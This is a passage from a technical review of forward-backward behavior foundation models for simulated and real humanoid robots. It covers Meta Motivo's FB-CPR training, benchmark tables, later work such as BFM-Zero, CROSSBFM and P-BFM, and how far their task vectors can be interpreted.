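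L_D = −E_clips[log D(s, z)] − E_policies[log(1 − D(s, z))]

The loss pushes D towards 1 for pairs from the recordings and towards 0 for pairs from the policies. The optimal D is p_M/(p_M + p_π), so the reward log(D/(1 − D)) equals log(p_M/p_π). If a pair is three times as common in the recordings as in the agent's behaviour, D is 0.75 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If it is one ninth as common, D is 0.1 and the reward is about −2.2.

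A second critic, Q, learns the discounted sum of this reward in the ordinary way:

L_Q = E[(Q(s, a, z) − log(D(s₁, z)/(1 − D(s₁, z))) − γ Q̄(s₁, a₁, z))²]

where a₁ is the action that π_z takes in s₁. The final loss for the policy combines both critics:

L(π) = −E[F(s, a, z)ᵀz + αQ(s, a, z)]

Tirinzoni and colleagues set α to 0.01 and multiply it by the current average size of F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Although α is small, a steady discriminator reward of 1 makes the second term half as large as a typical FB value, because with γ = 0.98 that reward adds up to Q = 50.

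The discriminator needs z as an input to measure whether a policy's behavior matches the clip that z encodes. Without z, a policy given the vector of a crawling clip could score well by walking, since people walk in other clips.

As in dual-value FB, the extra term keeps π_z from purely maximising the decoded reward of z. F still learns which states the actual policy visits. A map of the predicted visits F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) would therefore show the influence of the recordings, but a map of the decoded reward B(s)ᵀC⁻¹z would not.

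### Where the training vectors come from

FB-CPR draws the task vectors for training from three sources:

| Share | Task vector | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | average of B over a clip segment | reproducing the recordings |
| 20% | B(s) for a state in the agent's own data | reaching poses |
| 20% | random direction on the sphere of radius √d | all other tasks |

The clip vectors also give the discriminator harder examples to learn from. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained on clip vectors alone, reward scores fell and the tracking of recorded motions did not improve. Training on random vectors alone was much worse on every measure.

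The agent collects its own data from 50 simulated bodies in parallel as it trains. One episode in five starts from a random falling position. The rest start from a state in a recorded motion, and motions that the agent follows badly come up more often. Training took 30 million steps, about 12 days of simulated time, with d = 256.

### The tests

The recordings come from AMASS, a collection of motion-capture datasets. After removing motions that involve objects, Tirinzoni and colleagues had 8,902 training motions lasting 29 hours and 990 test motions lasting 3 hours. They tested three kinds of prompt:

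- **Rewards.** The agent has 300 steps, or 10 seconds, to earn a reward between 0 and 1 per step. There are 45 such tasks, including walking, raising the arms, spinning and crawling. One appendix gives the number as 55, but the results list 45.
- **Poses.** The agent has to reach one of 50 hand-picked poses. It succeeds if it comes within a set distance of the pose at any time. A second measure, proximity, averages its closeness to the pose over the episode.
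- **Motions.** The agent starts in the first state of a recording and succeeds if it stays close to the recording at every step. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is a more lenient measure that tolerates differences in timing.

To encode a motion, the agent computes a new task vector at every step from roughly the next eight states of the recording, instead of averaging once over the whole demonstration. This moving window preserves the order of the states, which a single average loses. Each motion therefore corresponds to a sequence of task vectors, each covering about a quarter of a second.

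For rewards, Tirinzoni and colleagues used a weighted average over 100,000 stored states:

z ∝ E[exp(10 r(s)) r(s) B(s)]

The Meta Motivo paper found that weighting the regression by reward worked better than standard regression. The weights don't change the direction of the vector z if the reward is always 0 or 1. But with a graded reward, a state with a reward of 1 counts about 300 times as much as a state with a reward of 0.5, instead of twice as much. The vector then mostly represents the states with the highest rewards, and two rewards that differ only in their lower values can have nearly the same vector. The vector for the sum of two graded rewards is also no longer the sum of their vectors.

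### Results

The strongest baselines are trained from scratch for one task at a time, using TD3 for each reward and pose and PHC, a specialised tracking algorithm, for each motion. MPPI plans by trying out actions in the true simulator. Goal-TD3 is a single network trained to reach any pose. ASE, the closest competitor, also learns from recordings and accepts rewards, but its discriminator does not take z as input.

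| Method | Reward return | Pose success | Pose proximity | Tracking success, test motions | EMD, test motions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, one agent per task | 250 | 98% | 0.98 | – | – |
| PHC, one agent per motion | – | – | – | 94% | 1.14 |
| MPPI in the true simulator | 179 | 73% | 0.47 | – | – |
| Goal-TD3 | – | 44% | 0.67 | 91% | 1.41 |
| ASE | 106 | 22% | 0.46 | 40% | 1.99 |
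| Plain FB | 24 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 8.19 |
| FB-CPR, 25 million parameters | 152 | 48% | 0.68 | 83% | 1.39 |
| FB-CPR, 288 million parameters | 180 | 66% | 0.82 | 84% | 1.13 |

On reward tasks, the base model earned 61% of single-task TD3's return. This comparison slightly favours TD3, because Tirinzoni and colleagues took the best of five TD3 runs for each task but averaged FB-CPR's score over five runs. Goal-TD3 followed recordings better than FB-CPR, but it cannot take a reward function as a prompt.

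The paper's headline result is that FB-CPR reaches 73.4% of the performance of the best specialised algorithms. This figure is the mean of seven scores, four of which measure motion tracking, where the model does best. Weighting reward, pose and motion-tracking tasks equally lowers it to 68%.

The 83% success rate on test motions matches the rate on training motions, so the agent does not just memorise the recordings. However, the test motions make up a tenth of the same collections and may closely resemble the training motions. Success also varied by collection, from 96% on the 318 test clips in KIT to 24% on the five in BMLhandball.

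The larger model uses transformer-style blocks instead of plain network layers. It raised the reward score from 61% to 72% of TD3's and pose success from 48% to 66%, but barely changed tracking success. The paper does not report how much this model's results vary between training runs.

Zero-shot prompting is also fast. Computing the vector for a reward and running the policy for 300 steps took about 12 seconds, while MPPI needed at least 30 minutes. Meta published the model with its code. PYMNTS's *Meta Says Foundation Model Gives Virtual Embodied Agents Human-Like Movements* repeats the company's claim that the model adjusts to changes in gravity and wind without training for them, but the paper's evaluation does not test this.

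### Which rewards the vectors capture

The reward scores vary widely by type of task:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | TD3 return | FB-CPR return | FB-CPR as share of TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 274 | 245 | 89% |
| Walking and running upright | 8 | 251 | 219 | 87% |
| Holding a position on the ground | 6 | 275 | 194 | 71% |
| Moving with the pelvis low | 4 | 271 | 179 | 67% |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 267 | 153 | 57% |
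| Crawling | 8 | 211 | 75 | 48% |
| Spinning around an axis | 6 | 252 | 108 | 40% |
| Jumping | 1 | 91 | 35 | 38% |
| Handstand | 1 | 251 | 41 | 16% |

The arm-raising tasks give a clue about the encoding, because FB-CPR did worse when a hand had to be at medium height. Each hand has to be low (below 0.8 metres), at medium height (1.4 to 1.6 metres) or high (above 1.8 metres). FB-CPR averaged 82% of TD3's return in the four tasks with no hand at medium height and 37% in the five tasks with at least one. ASE showed the same pattern.

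The result resembles the failure of raw coordinates as features, which could represent "as far right as possible" but not "at this point". A sum of features that vary smoothly with hand height can have its maximum at the top or bottom of the range, but rewarding a narrow band in the middle takes finer features. Tirinzoni and colleagues did not decode the vectors to check this explanation. Another possible reason is that few recordings show people holding their hands at that height. Scores for holding both hands at medium height also varied between training runs, with a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 98.

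### What human raters saw

Tirinzoni and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare videos of FB-CPR and TD3 on all 45 rewards and 50 poses. The TD3 video for each task came from the best of three agents. The raters judged whether each agent had done the task and which one looked more human, without knowing which agent was which. The videos appeared in random positions.

On reward tasks, raters judged FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. They judged the two about equally successful, although TD3 earned much higher returns. On poses, they judged FB-CPR more human-like in 69% of cases, TD3 in 6%, and the two equal in 20%. The paper gives contradictory success rates for the poses, with TD3 higher in the main text and FB-CPR higher in an appendix.

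The ratings show that returns understate how well FB-CPR does what a person would want. A reward function usually describes only part of what its author has in mind, so TD3 can find unnatural movements that score well. But the raters sometimes preferred FB-CPR's movements on tasks they thought it had failed, so looking human is not evidence that it followed the prompt.

### When the reward leaves behaviour open

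Tirinzoni and colleagues tested this directly with deliberately vague rewards. One of them paid 1 whenever the squared horizontal speed exceeded 2 and 0 otherwise:

r(s) = 1 if v_x² + v_y² > 2, else 0

This reward does not specify a direction, posture or gait, so running backwards or sideways would have earned the same reward. The agent ran forwards like a person. Tirinzoni and colleagues suggest that it runs forwards because most of the running clips show people doing so.

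Another reward was for standing still with the right ankle above a threshold height. The agent raised its foot to a medium height when the threshold was 0.5 and raised it high when the threshold was 1.2. The high pose would have satisfied both rewards, so the first reward did not require the lower pose.

The missing details could enter in two ways, which matter differently for interpretation. First, they may already be in the vector. With a finite d, the decoded reward is an approximation that depends on the states in the agent's data. If most fast-moving states in the data come from running forwards, the vector may favour running forwards. Comparing the decoded rewards for forward and backward running could show this.

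The details may also come from the policy. The discriminator learned from clips with similar vectors, and the second critic pushes the policy towards those clips. This preference is stored in the policy network's weights and does not appear in the decoded reward. Tirinzoni and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

Many of the standard rewards penalise large control actions to discourage rapid, unnatural movement, but the vector cannot encode this penalty because B takes only a state as input. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that they rely entirely on training with the recordings to avoid such movements. The agent may therefore still move calmly.

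In Meta Motivo, the vector only partly specifies what the agent does. A person could correctly decode it as "move fast" and still fail to predict that the agent will run forwards with a human gait. To predict that, they would need the recordings, the policy or a map of the states that F predicts the agent will visit.

### Composed rewards and mixed vectors

Tirinzoni and colleagues combined rewards in two ways. They first paired walking forwards with each of the nine arm positions. Because the arm-raising rewards favour standing still, they used a weighted average of the two rewards and encoded the result as a new reward.

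FB-CPR earned an average return of 133 on these nine tasks, or 74% of TD3's 181, while ASE earned 115. The 74% is higher than the 57% for arm-raising alone, but the reward is a weighted average, so an agent that walked and ignored its arms would still earn part of it. The returns alone therefore do not show that FB-CPR did both. In the paper's illustrated example, FB-CPR walked with its hands at medium height, while ASE raised them too high. About 98% of the raters found FB-CPR more natural than TD3.

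In the other test, they computed vectors z₁ and z₂ for two rewards and ran the policies for αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂, with α going from 0 to 1. The behaviour changed smoothly with α, and intermediate vectors often produced combinations of the two tasks, such as running with the left hand up or moving while spinning.

Ordinary FB theory predicts this when the agent can satisfy both rewards at once, because adding task vectors adds their rewards. Addition still works in practice even though the weighted encoding and the discriminator both break the exact theory. But Tirinzoni and colleagues chose pairs of rewards that could be combined, and they show the results as videos without counting successes.

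### Which parts of the algorithm matter

Without the term F(s, a, z)ᵀz in the policy's loss, the agent still imitates clips encoded by B, but its reward and tracking scores fall. FB therefore does more than encode the recordings. When the discriminator is not given z, tracking gets worse while reward scores stay about the same.

Scores rose with the dimension d up to 128 or 256. With d = 32 or 64, the agent could not learn cartwheels, backflips or yoga poses. At d = 512, B collapsed and scores fell. Tirinzoni and colleagues attribute this mostly to settings they had not adjusted for the larger d, such as the size of F and the batch size of 1,024 transitions, which was probably too small for estimating the matrix C.

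They also tested whether good data alone would be enough by training FB offline, with advantage weighting, on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had collected. After the same number of updates, offline FB performed substantially worse than FB-CPR. The dataset contained everything the successful agent had experienced, but an offline agent cannot test its overestimates of unseen actions. Offline FB also lacked the discriminator, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from offline training itself.

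In another test, a trained FB-CPR policy labelled the recordings with actions. Training the algorithm's policy to copy these actions worked less well than training it with the discriminator, which did not use them.

A simulated two-legged walker allowed a cleaner comparison because exploration can produce good data for it. Tirinzoni and colleagues defined 90 running, spinning and crawling tasks that varied in speed and direction. They trained TD3 on 48 of them to produce demonstrations, added demonstrations of reaching poses, and tested on the other 42. The scores for rewards and demonstrations are fractions of the single-task expert's return, averaged over ten seeds.

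| Method | Data | Rewards | Demonstrations | Pose proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB, online | its own | 0.19 | 0.19 | 121 |
| FB, offline | RND | 0.52 | 0.43 | 127 |
| FB, offline | RND and demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.56 | 211 |
| FB with advantage weighting, offline | demonstrations | 0.51 | 0.54 | 280 |
| FB-CPR, online | its own, guided by demonstrations | 0.71 | 0.75 | 297 |
| FB-CPR, discriminator without z | its own, guided by demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 259 |

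Plain FB collecting its own data scored lowest, even on this simple body. Tirinzoni and colleagues conclude that its representation collapsed for lack of useful samples, and that the poor representation then prevented exploration. The same FB loss reached 0.52 with RND data, so the data were the main difference. The table supports their explanation but does not prove it, because it reports scores and not what B could represent.

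On the walker, unlike on the humanoid, removing z from the discriminator helped with rewards and demonstrations. Tirinzoni and colleagues think this is because the walker's demonstrations came from optimal policies and covered similar states, so reaching any of those states was a good guide. Human recordings vary much more. The walker's demonstrations also came from the same families of tasks as the test, which gave the guided methods an advantage they would not have on new kinds of tasks.

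In mazes with a four-legged robot, online FB never reached a goal. FB-CPR succeeded 90% of the time in the medium maze and 53% in the large one, compared with 67% and 28% for offline FB with advantage weighting. Each goal was a target position with the rest of the state filled in at random, so B(g) worked as a goal even though most of its input was irrelevant.

### The structure of the task vectors

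Tirinzoni and colleagues also tested whether different task vectors make the humanoid behave differently. They drew 100,000 pairs of random vectors, ran the two policies in each pair from the same starting state and measured the EMD between the resulting movements. The average was 4.70 for FB-CPR, 3.91 for ASE and 3.36 for CALM, another method that imitates recordings. They judged by eye that movements more than 4.5 apart are different behaviours. Random vectors in Meta Motivo therefore usually select different behaviours, so the model had not collapsed onto a few policies.

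To see whether these behaviours resembled the recordings, Tirinzoni and colleagues ran 10,000 random vectors for 200 steps each and found the recording closest to each result. FB-CPR matched more of the training motions than the other methods, and its matches were spread more evenly. Most of ASE's vectors led to a few motions. FB-CPR's movements were also further from their closest recording than those of ASE and CALM. They interpret this as a sign that FB-CPR learned more than imitation, but a clumsy movement could be as far from the recordings as a useful new one.

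They also checked whether rewards and motions with the same meaning have similar vectors. For each of five categories (jumping, running, walking, crawling, and headstands or cartwheels), they picked a typical clip, added clips with similar movements, and encoded the middle of each one. They also encoded one reward per category. They plotted the vectors with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, shows high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions. The clips of each category formed a cluster, and each reward fell in or near the matching cluster.

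The grouping of the clips is weak evidence, because similar clips contain similar states and any smooth B would give them similar vectors. The position of the rewards is more informative, because a reward for walking ended up near clips of walking even though reward vectors come from a formula applied to the agent's own data and clip vectors come from recordings of people. This suggests that someone could label an unknown vector by finding the nearest clips. However, the evidence is limited to five rewards shown in a picture, with no measure of how often the nearest clip has the right label.

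Nearby clips would show only roughly what the vector represents, not whether the agent can do it. The crawling task in the picture rewards crawling face down at a speed of 2, and its vector lies with the crawling clips. On that task FB-CPR scored 23 and TD3 scored 292. The vector appears to represent the right kind of movement, so the failure is probably in the policy.

### Movements on the ground

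Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the agent is weak at movements on the ground and other tasks far from the motion-capture data. The agent also falls and stands up unnaturally at times. In the crawling tasks, FB-CPR scored 131 for holding a face-down crawling position without moving, close to TD3's 146, but it failed when it also had to move forwards.

In the pose tests, the base model never reached any pose that involves lying or sitting on the ground, while TD3 reached all of them. Yet with reward prompts for sitting or lying down, FB-CPR earned about 70% of TD3's return. Any position on the back can earn a reward for lying that way, but a pose prompt requires one particular arrangement of all the limbs. For two of the sitting poses, average proximity was about 0.6 even though success was zero, so the agent got near the pose without reaching it. The agent in the discrete maze also often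 stopped next to its goal when d was small. For the humanoid, the cause could be a blurred B, a weak policy or the training that keeps the policy close to the recordings, and Tirinzoni and colleagues did not test which.

Meta Motivo has no vector for a place in a room, because its state describes the body relative to its own position and facing direction. The model cannot represent objects either. *BFM-Zero*, which carries FB-CPR over to a real robot, has a similar limit. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out that its B takes only the robot's own state as input, so a reward that depends on a door or a cube is not a function of that input. *I-BFM* (2026) adds objects and contacts to the state for this reason, and *P-BFM* (2026) lets the policy perceive the terrain while the task vector stays independent of it.

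## Searching, combining and transferring task vectors in trained models

An engineer can use task vectors without knowing what their components mean if similar vectors produce similar behaviour and combined vectors produce predictable behaviour. Several groups have now done this with trained FB models, and their results bear on interpretation in different ways. If researchers compute a vector from a known task and the agent then does the task, they have evidence of encoding. For evidence of decoding, they need to start from a vector and predict what the agent will do. If they only try many vectors and keep the ones that work, they can control the agent but may still know nothing about what the vectors mean.

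### Imitation from a few demonstrations

Behavior foundation models were first used for imitation. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) traces their name to the work of Pirotta and colleagues, whose agent imitated new behaviours from a few demonstrations without further reinforcement learning. According to the survey, the same pretrained model supports behavioural cloning, reward inference and distribution matching.

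Behavioral cloning looks for the z whose policy is most likely to take the recorded actions, so it needs demonstrations that include actions. Reward inference needs only states and averages their backward embeddings. Distribution matching looks for a policy that visits the same states as the demonstrator. F makes this possible without running any policy, because the expected discounted sum of B under π_z is CF(s₀, a₀, z), where s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action. The user can compute the same sum over the demonstration and search for a z that makes the two equal.

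In the three-state cycle, averaging B over several full rounds gave a vector for which staying in state 2 was as good as going round. Matching distinguishes the two behaviours, because a demonstrator who starts in state 0 and keeps going round has the discounted sum (0.286, 1.143, 0.571), while a policy that stops in state 2 has (0, 1, 1). The search would therefore accept z = (1/3, 0, 0), whose policy goes round. That vector decodes to a reward at state 0, but (1, 0, 1/3) selects the same policy, so a user can recover the demonstrator's behaviour without knowing what the demonstrator wanted.

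### Prompting a real robot

*BFM-Zero* trains an FB model for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The policy receives only what the robot's sensors can measure, such as joint angles and the direction of gravity, and a short history of these readings and its own actions. F and B receive the full simulated state during training. To prepare the policy for real hardware, *BFM-Zero* varies masses and friction in the simulator and pushes the robot at random. It keeps the discriminator of FB-CPR and adds a critic that penalises slipping feet, joints near their limits and other movements that the simulator models badly. The policy is therefore trained on three objectives, and the reward decoded from z is only one of them.

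The team tested 24 reward prompts in simulation, each worth up to 500 points. The deployable model averaged 222, about 26% below the 299 averaged by a version that saw the full state and trained without random variations. The deployable model's errors were only 2.5% higher in following motions and 10.7% higher in reaching poses.

On the real robot, one model followed recorded walks and dances, moved through a series of poses, and walked at requested speeds. Adding two rewards made it walk backwards with its arms raised. The paper shows most of this in pictures and videos, without success counts. The team measured the tracking error for six motions and found it about 40% larger than in the randomised simulator. They put the gap at 0.0117 radians per joint, which they calculated by dividing the length of a 29-number error vector by 29. The usual conversion divides by √29, which gives about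 0.06 radians, or 3.6 degrees.

These prompts are evidence of encoding, and they also show how much the vector for a reward depends on the states used to compute it. The team estimated each vector from 400,000 states drawn at random from the training data. Different draws gave different vectors, and a few of those for a standing task performed very poorly. With a reward for raised arms, the agent raised them in visibly different ways depending on the draw.

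The source of the states mattered too. States from the human recordings gave better vectors for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while states from the agent's own experience gave better ones for turning, crouching and walking low. A reward prompt thus corresponds to a spread of vectors, which shifts depending on the dataset.

### Evidence for "explainable" and "smooth"

The abstract of *BFM-Zero* calls the space of task vectors explainable and smooth. The best support for "explainable" is a classification test. The BFM-Zero team split the recordings into 862 ten-second clips and encoded each one as a vector. They then averaged the vectors in each category of movement, such as dancing or falling and getting up, and gave every clip the label of the nearest average. The label was right for 78.8% of the clips. Tirinzoni and colleagues ran no such test in the Meta Motivo study, where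 they showed clusters only in a picture.

This is a simple form of decoding, since it turns a vector into the name of a movement. The test probably overstates how well the method would work on new vectors, because each clip contributed to the average used to classify it and many clips come from the same long recording. The test also covered only vectors computed from clips, so it does not show whether the labels work for vectors computed from rewards.

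The team also ran 1,000 random vectors and counted a clip as covered if it was the closest match to at least one of the resulting movements. This covered 26% of the clips. Coverage reached 100% when they also counted clips up to 0.7 farther away than the closest match, measured in earth mover's distance. That allowance is generous. Most movements were about 1.5 from their closest clip, so a covered clip could be 2.2 away, and the team describes a distance of 2 as almost the average between two random movements. The test is better evidence that random vectors produce varied behaviour than that they reproduce the recordings.

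In a smooth space, a small change in z causes a small change in behaviour. The team did not measure this directly. They point out that the robot moves fluently from pose to pose when the prompt changes abruptly, but a policy trained to move naturally might do so even if neighbouring vectors stood for unrelated poses. As further evidence, they interpolated between two vectors by computing the point halfway between them along the sphere, then ran its policy in simulation and on the robot. Pictures show a plausible mixture of the two behaviours, but the team gives no score.

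The halfway point between two vectors of equal length is their sum, rescaled. As with Meta Motivo's mixed vectors, a blend is correct when the agent can satisfy both rewards at once. If the vectors stand for two incompatible poses, however, an agent with an exact model would go to one of them, and a pose in between would be the same error as in the ring of eight states. Smooth blending can therefore come from correct addition or from a B that is too coarse to distinguish two goals.

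### Interpolation inside a search

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* tests interpolation quantitatively. Quality-diversity methods search for many good solutions that behave differently. The designer chooses two measurements of behaviour, such as how much of the time each foot of a walker touches the ground, and divides their values into a grid of 50 × 50 cells. Each cell keeps the best solution found so far with that behaviour. In each round, the algorithm picks solutions from the grid, changes them slightly, runs them, and updates the grid with the results. The score is the total task reward over all filled cells.

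Such methods usually change the weights of a policy network, about 20,000 numbers in this study. The researchers instead froze an FB model and searched over the 50 numbers in its task vector. They ran 18 tasks in four environments, with 200,000 trial runs per search and five random seeds.

To test interpolation, the researchers created half of the new candidates by mixing two stored vectors in random proportions. With one of their search algorithms, this raised the score in 15 of the 18 tasks, by up to 17%. So a vector between two good vectors is often good too, and often fills a cell that random changes would have missed. Mixing the weights of two policy networks in the same way gave no consistent improvement. The researchers conclude that mixed vectors produce intermediate behaviour, but the score is only indirect evidence for this, because they did not compare the measurements of each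 mixture with those of its two parents.

The larger comparison shows where the space of task vectors is useful. The scores run from 0 to 1 within each environment:

| What the algorithm searches over | Walker | Robot arm with a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a policy network | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Weights, starting from a policy trained on the FB model's data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| A compact code learned from the stored networks | 0.74 | 0.09 |
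| Task vectors of an FB model | 0.98 | 0.58 |

Searching over network weights worked almost as well as searching over task vectors on the walker but did very poorly with the cube, because random changes to the weights almost never lead a robot to grasp something. On the cheetah, the plain search over task vectors scored below the best weight-based method on all four tasks, so the abstract's claim of consistent superiority holds for the averages but not for every variant and task.

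Ten thousand random task vectors, chosen without any search, also covered more cells than random networks did. An FB model with untrained weights did much worse than the trained one, so the variety comes from training.

These results show that task vectors are a usable control interface. The finished grid links up to 2,500 vectors to measured behaviour, so a reader could also crudely decode an unknown vector by looking up its nearest neighbours there. The study used the grids only to score the search.

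### When a search beats the computed vector

In the same study, a standard optimiser that searched for a single best vector reached a higher maximum reward than the vector from the usual formula, and the quality-diversity search beat both. The researchers attribute its advantage over the optimiser to variety, which keeps the search from settling too early on a mediocre solution. All three methods were tested on the same robots and environments, so the formula did not produce the best vector available in the model for these tasks.

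Some of the gap was unavoidable because several tasks reward the agent for using little energy. Energy use depends on the size of the agent's actions, which are not an input to B. A search that runs each candidate and measures its energy use avoids this problem.

The computed vector still helped the search. In another experiment, the researchers created new candidates by moving each stored vector 2% of the way towards the computed one. This raised the score in all 18 tasks compared with random changes alone, and worked about as well as following the gradient of a separately trained Q-function. This is evidence of encoding, because a direction computed from states and rewards improved many different behaviours at once.

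The researchers prove that the move approximates a Newton step, which uses the objective's curvature to move toward its optimum. The proof assumes that the objective curves in every direction around the computed vector. But lengthening a vector does not change the best policy, so the objective must be flat in at least one direction. The approximation also holds only near the computed vector, while the stored vectors may lie anywhere on the sphere.

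They also followed an FB model through its training on one maze task and one cube task. The quality-diversity score rose steeply in the first 40,000 training steps and soon levelled off, while the performance of the computed vector kept improving long afterwards. Early in training, the model therefore already contained useful policies that could not yet be found with the formula. Judging the embeddings by how useful the space was for search would have made them seem ready before they were.

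Searching over z also helped the Unitree G1, although two of the three experiments changed the conditions the robot faced. In the first and third, *BFM-Zero* used the cross-entropy method, which draws many vectors around a starting point, runs each in the simulator, keeps the best few per cent and draws the next batch around those.

In the first experiment, the robot had to stand on one leg with an extra 4 kg on its torso. It lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds with the computed vector, but balanced for more than 15 seconds with the vector from the search. In the second, the team optimised a sequence of vectors for a leap on ground with different friction, using another sampling method that tries random variations of the sequence and makes them smaller as the search goes on. This reduced the tracking error by about 29%. The computed vectors may well have represented the right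 pose and the right leap. Training had varied the mass of each body part by only 5%, so the policy had never learned to carry the extra 4 kg, and the search found a vector that happened to compensate.

The third experiment left the robot unchanged and varied the dimension d. The results below, averaged over two training runs, are errors for motions and poses (lower is better) and returns for rewards (higher is better).

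| d | Tracking error | Pose error | Reward return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.40 | 1.69 | 214 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 273 |
| 512 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 307 |
| 1,024 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 252 |

The model with d = 1,024 followed motions better than any other but did worse on rewards, particularly for walking sideways and backwards. After a search of 20 rounds with 1,024 vectors each, it matched or beat the models with d = 32 and d = 256 on the tasks the team selected. The model therefore had good policies for these tasks that the computed vectors did not select. The team suggests that computing a vector is harder in a larger space. Touati and Ollivier's bound on sampling error is consistent with this, since it doubles when d quadruples and the number of samples stays the same.

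The team did not decode the failed vectors, so it is unclear whether the encoding or the policy failed. As with zero-shot off-policy learning, the improved vector no longer decodes to the reward the user requested.

### One set of vectors for several robots

Task vectors do not transfer between training runs, so they do not transfer between robots either. *CROSSBFM* (Do, Phuong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training FB only once. It freezes the BFM-Zero model of the Unitree G1 and teaches three other humanoids, the M3, T1 and N1, to use that model's task vectors.

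The method depends on retargeting, which adapts a recording of human movement to a particular robot's body. Do and colleagues retargeted every clip to all the robots with the same timing, so a given frame shows each robot at the same point in the same movement. The procedure has three steps.

1. For each frame, compute the G1's backward embedding and rescale it to the usual length.
2. Train one encoder for all the new robots to produce that vector from their version of the frame. Its input has fixed slots for 33 joints and 8 body parts, and a flag marks the slots that a robot lacks.
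3. Train a policy for each robot to follow the movement when it receives only the vector and the robot's own sensor readings.

Training the encoder took less than an hour on one graphics card and training the policies took about 10 more hours, whereas FB training for one robot took on the order of 100 hours. When following motions, the new policies had an average joint error at most 0.025 radians larger than that of policies given the target joint angles.

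Reward prompts required more care. When Do and colleagues first computed the vectors from the G1's states and its original B, the three robots averaged 0.183 of the normalised return over 41 rewards. Computing them from each robot's own retargeted clips raised the average to 0.431. They also rescaled the reward thresholds, so that a hand height of 1 metre became 0.82 metres for a smaller robot and 1.157 for a larger one. Returns roughly tripled on the M3 and N1 but rose only 14% on the T1. The paper attributes the gain to the choice of states, because a state that the G1 can reach may be impossible for another body.

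They then trained the encoder on two of the robots and tested it on the third. The score is this encoder's improvement over random vectors, as a share of the improvement from an encoder trained on all three robots.

| Robot left out | Similarity to the G1's vectors (1 = same direction) | Share of tracking improvement kept |
|---|---|---|
| M3 | 0.63 | 89% |
| N1 | 0.59 | 56% |
| T1 | 0.25 | 13% |

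The T1 is smaller than the others and built differently. Each left-out robot used a policy already trained on its own body, so only the encoder had to generalise.

The M3 result shows why it is risky to infer a task vector from behaviour. A similarity of 0.63 corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees, and vectors that far apart decode to clearly different rewards. Yet the robot moved almost as well with one as with the other. Do and colleagues note the practical consequence that the policy tolerates errors in the vector as long as it falls in the right cluster.

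The study is good evidence of encoding, since motions, poses and rewards all led to usable vectors on new bodies. If someone worked out what a direction in the G1's space stands for, the finding should also carry over to the other robots. But the new robots have no F of their own, and their policies learned to follow recordings, so the theorem that π_z is optimal for the decoded reward of z does not apply to those policies.

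### The same vector on different terrain

A robot has to move differently on stairs than on flat ground, even if the user wants the same thing. *P-BFM* gives B the state of the body without the terrain, gives F the terrain as well, and gives the policy images from a depth camera. A reward for walking with raised arms therefore has the same vector on stairs as on a floor, and the policy determines how high to lift the feet. The inputs were divided similarly in Ms. Pacman, where B received only the character's position and F's input included the monsters.

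Training used 40 recordings of people, all made on flat ground, and 192 million simulated steps on varied terrain. The P-BFM researchers report that the model followed motions more accurately and recovered better from pushes than the controllers they compared it with.

They also found that, with these vectors, an agent could reproduce the style of a movement while drifting off course or stepping on the spot in front of an obstacle. They attributed this to weak supervision of the body's overall motion, and gave the policy a target heading and a target horizontal velocity as separate inputs, each with its own critic. The heading reward, for example, is −(1 − cos Δψ), where Δψ is the angle between the robot's heading and the target. An error of 30 degrees lowers the reward by 0.13, and an error of 90 degrees lowers it by 1.

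The command to the robot thus combines a learned vector, which needs decoding, with a heading and velocity, which a person defined and can read directly. Mixing designed signals with a learned B works, but it gives up some of the original idea, because the designers had to know in advance that users would care about heading and speed. The evidence concerns encoding and control, since the researchers compute vectors from known tasks and do not try to interpret vectors whose tasks are unknown.

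### Planning with several time horizons

In the last of these uses, a second network chooses the task vectors. Lin, Shi and Liu (2026), in *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, wanted one controller that could pick up a box, open a door and grasp an object. Their planner takes in camera images and outputs a sequence of task vectors, and a frozen FB model turns each vector into joint commands many times a second.

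Choosing vectors for such tasks exposes a conflict over the discount factor. Precise contact with an object needs a short horizon, and steady whole-body movement needs a long one. Lin and colleagues therefore trained F with two discount factors, given to it as an input, and kept a single B. Discounted sums are larger when γ is larger, so they multiplied each value by 1 − γ to put both on the same scale. The policy then maximises

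E[ τ log Σ p(γ) exp(Q̃_γ / τ) ]

where Q̃_γ is the rescaled value for one discount factor, p(γ) is its prior weight and τ sets how strongly the larger value dominates. With equal prior weights and τ = 0.1, values of 0.5 and 0.6 would get 27% and 73% of the influence on the policy. Because B is shared, a vector has the same decoded reward for both horizons. What changes from state to state is how far ahead the policy looks while pursuing it.

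Lin and colleagues first trained a separate expert policy for each task, then searched for task vectors that made the FB model take the same actions. Because different vectors can lead to similar actions over a short time, they chose among the candidates by adding a penalty on the distance between the task vector z and B(s), the vector for the robot's current state. The table gives success rates in per cent for complete tasks in simulation, with 128 variations of each.

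| Method | Pick up box | Open door | Grasp object | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert policy for each task | 100 | 89 | 97 | 95 |
| Vectors fitted to the expert, one horizon | 75 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| Vectors fitted to the expert, two horizons | 82 | 84 | 53 | 73 |
| Vectors computed with B from a reference motion | 0 | 0.4 | 14 | 5 |
| Replay of fitted vectors | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| One planner for all three tasks | 42 | 54 | 30 | 42 |

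The second horizon raised the average by 4 points, helping with the box and the door but hurting grasping. The fourth row, which matters most for interpretation, uses the standard formula for following a motion. It almost always fails, even though the frozen model can do the tasks most of the time with fitted vectors. A motion describes only the robot's body and leaves out the forces needed to lift a box. The fitted vectors work as commands, but that is no reason to think they decode to "lift the box", and B has no input that could represent the box.

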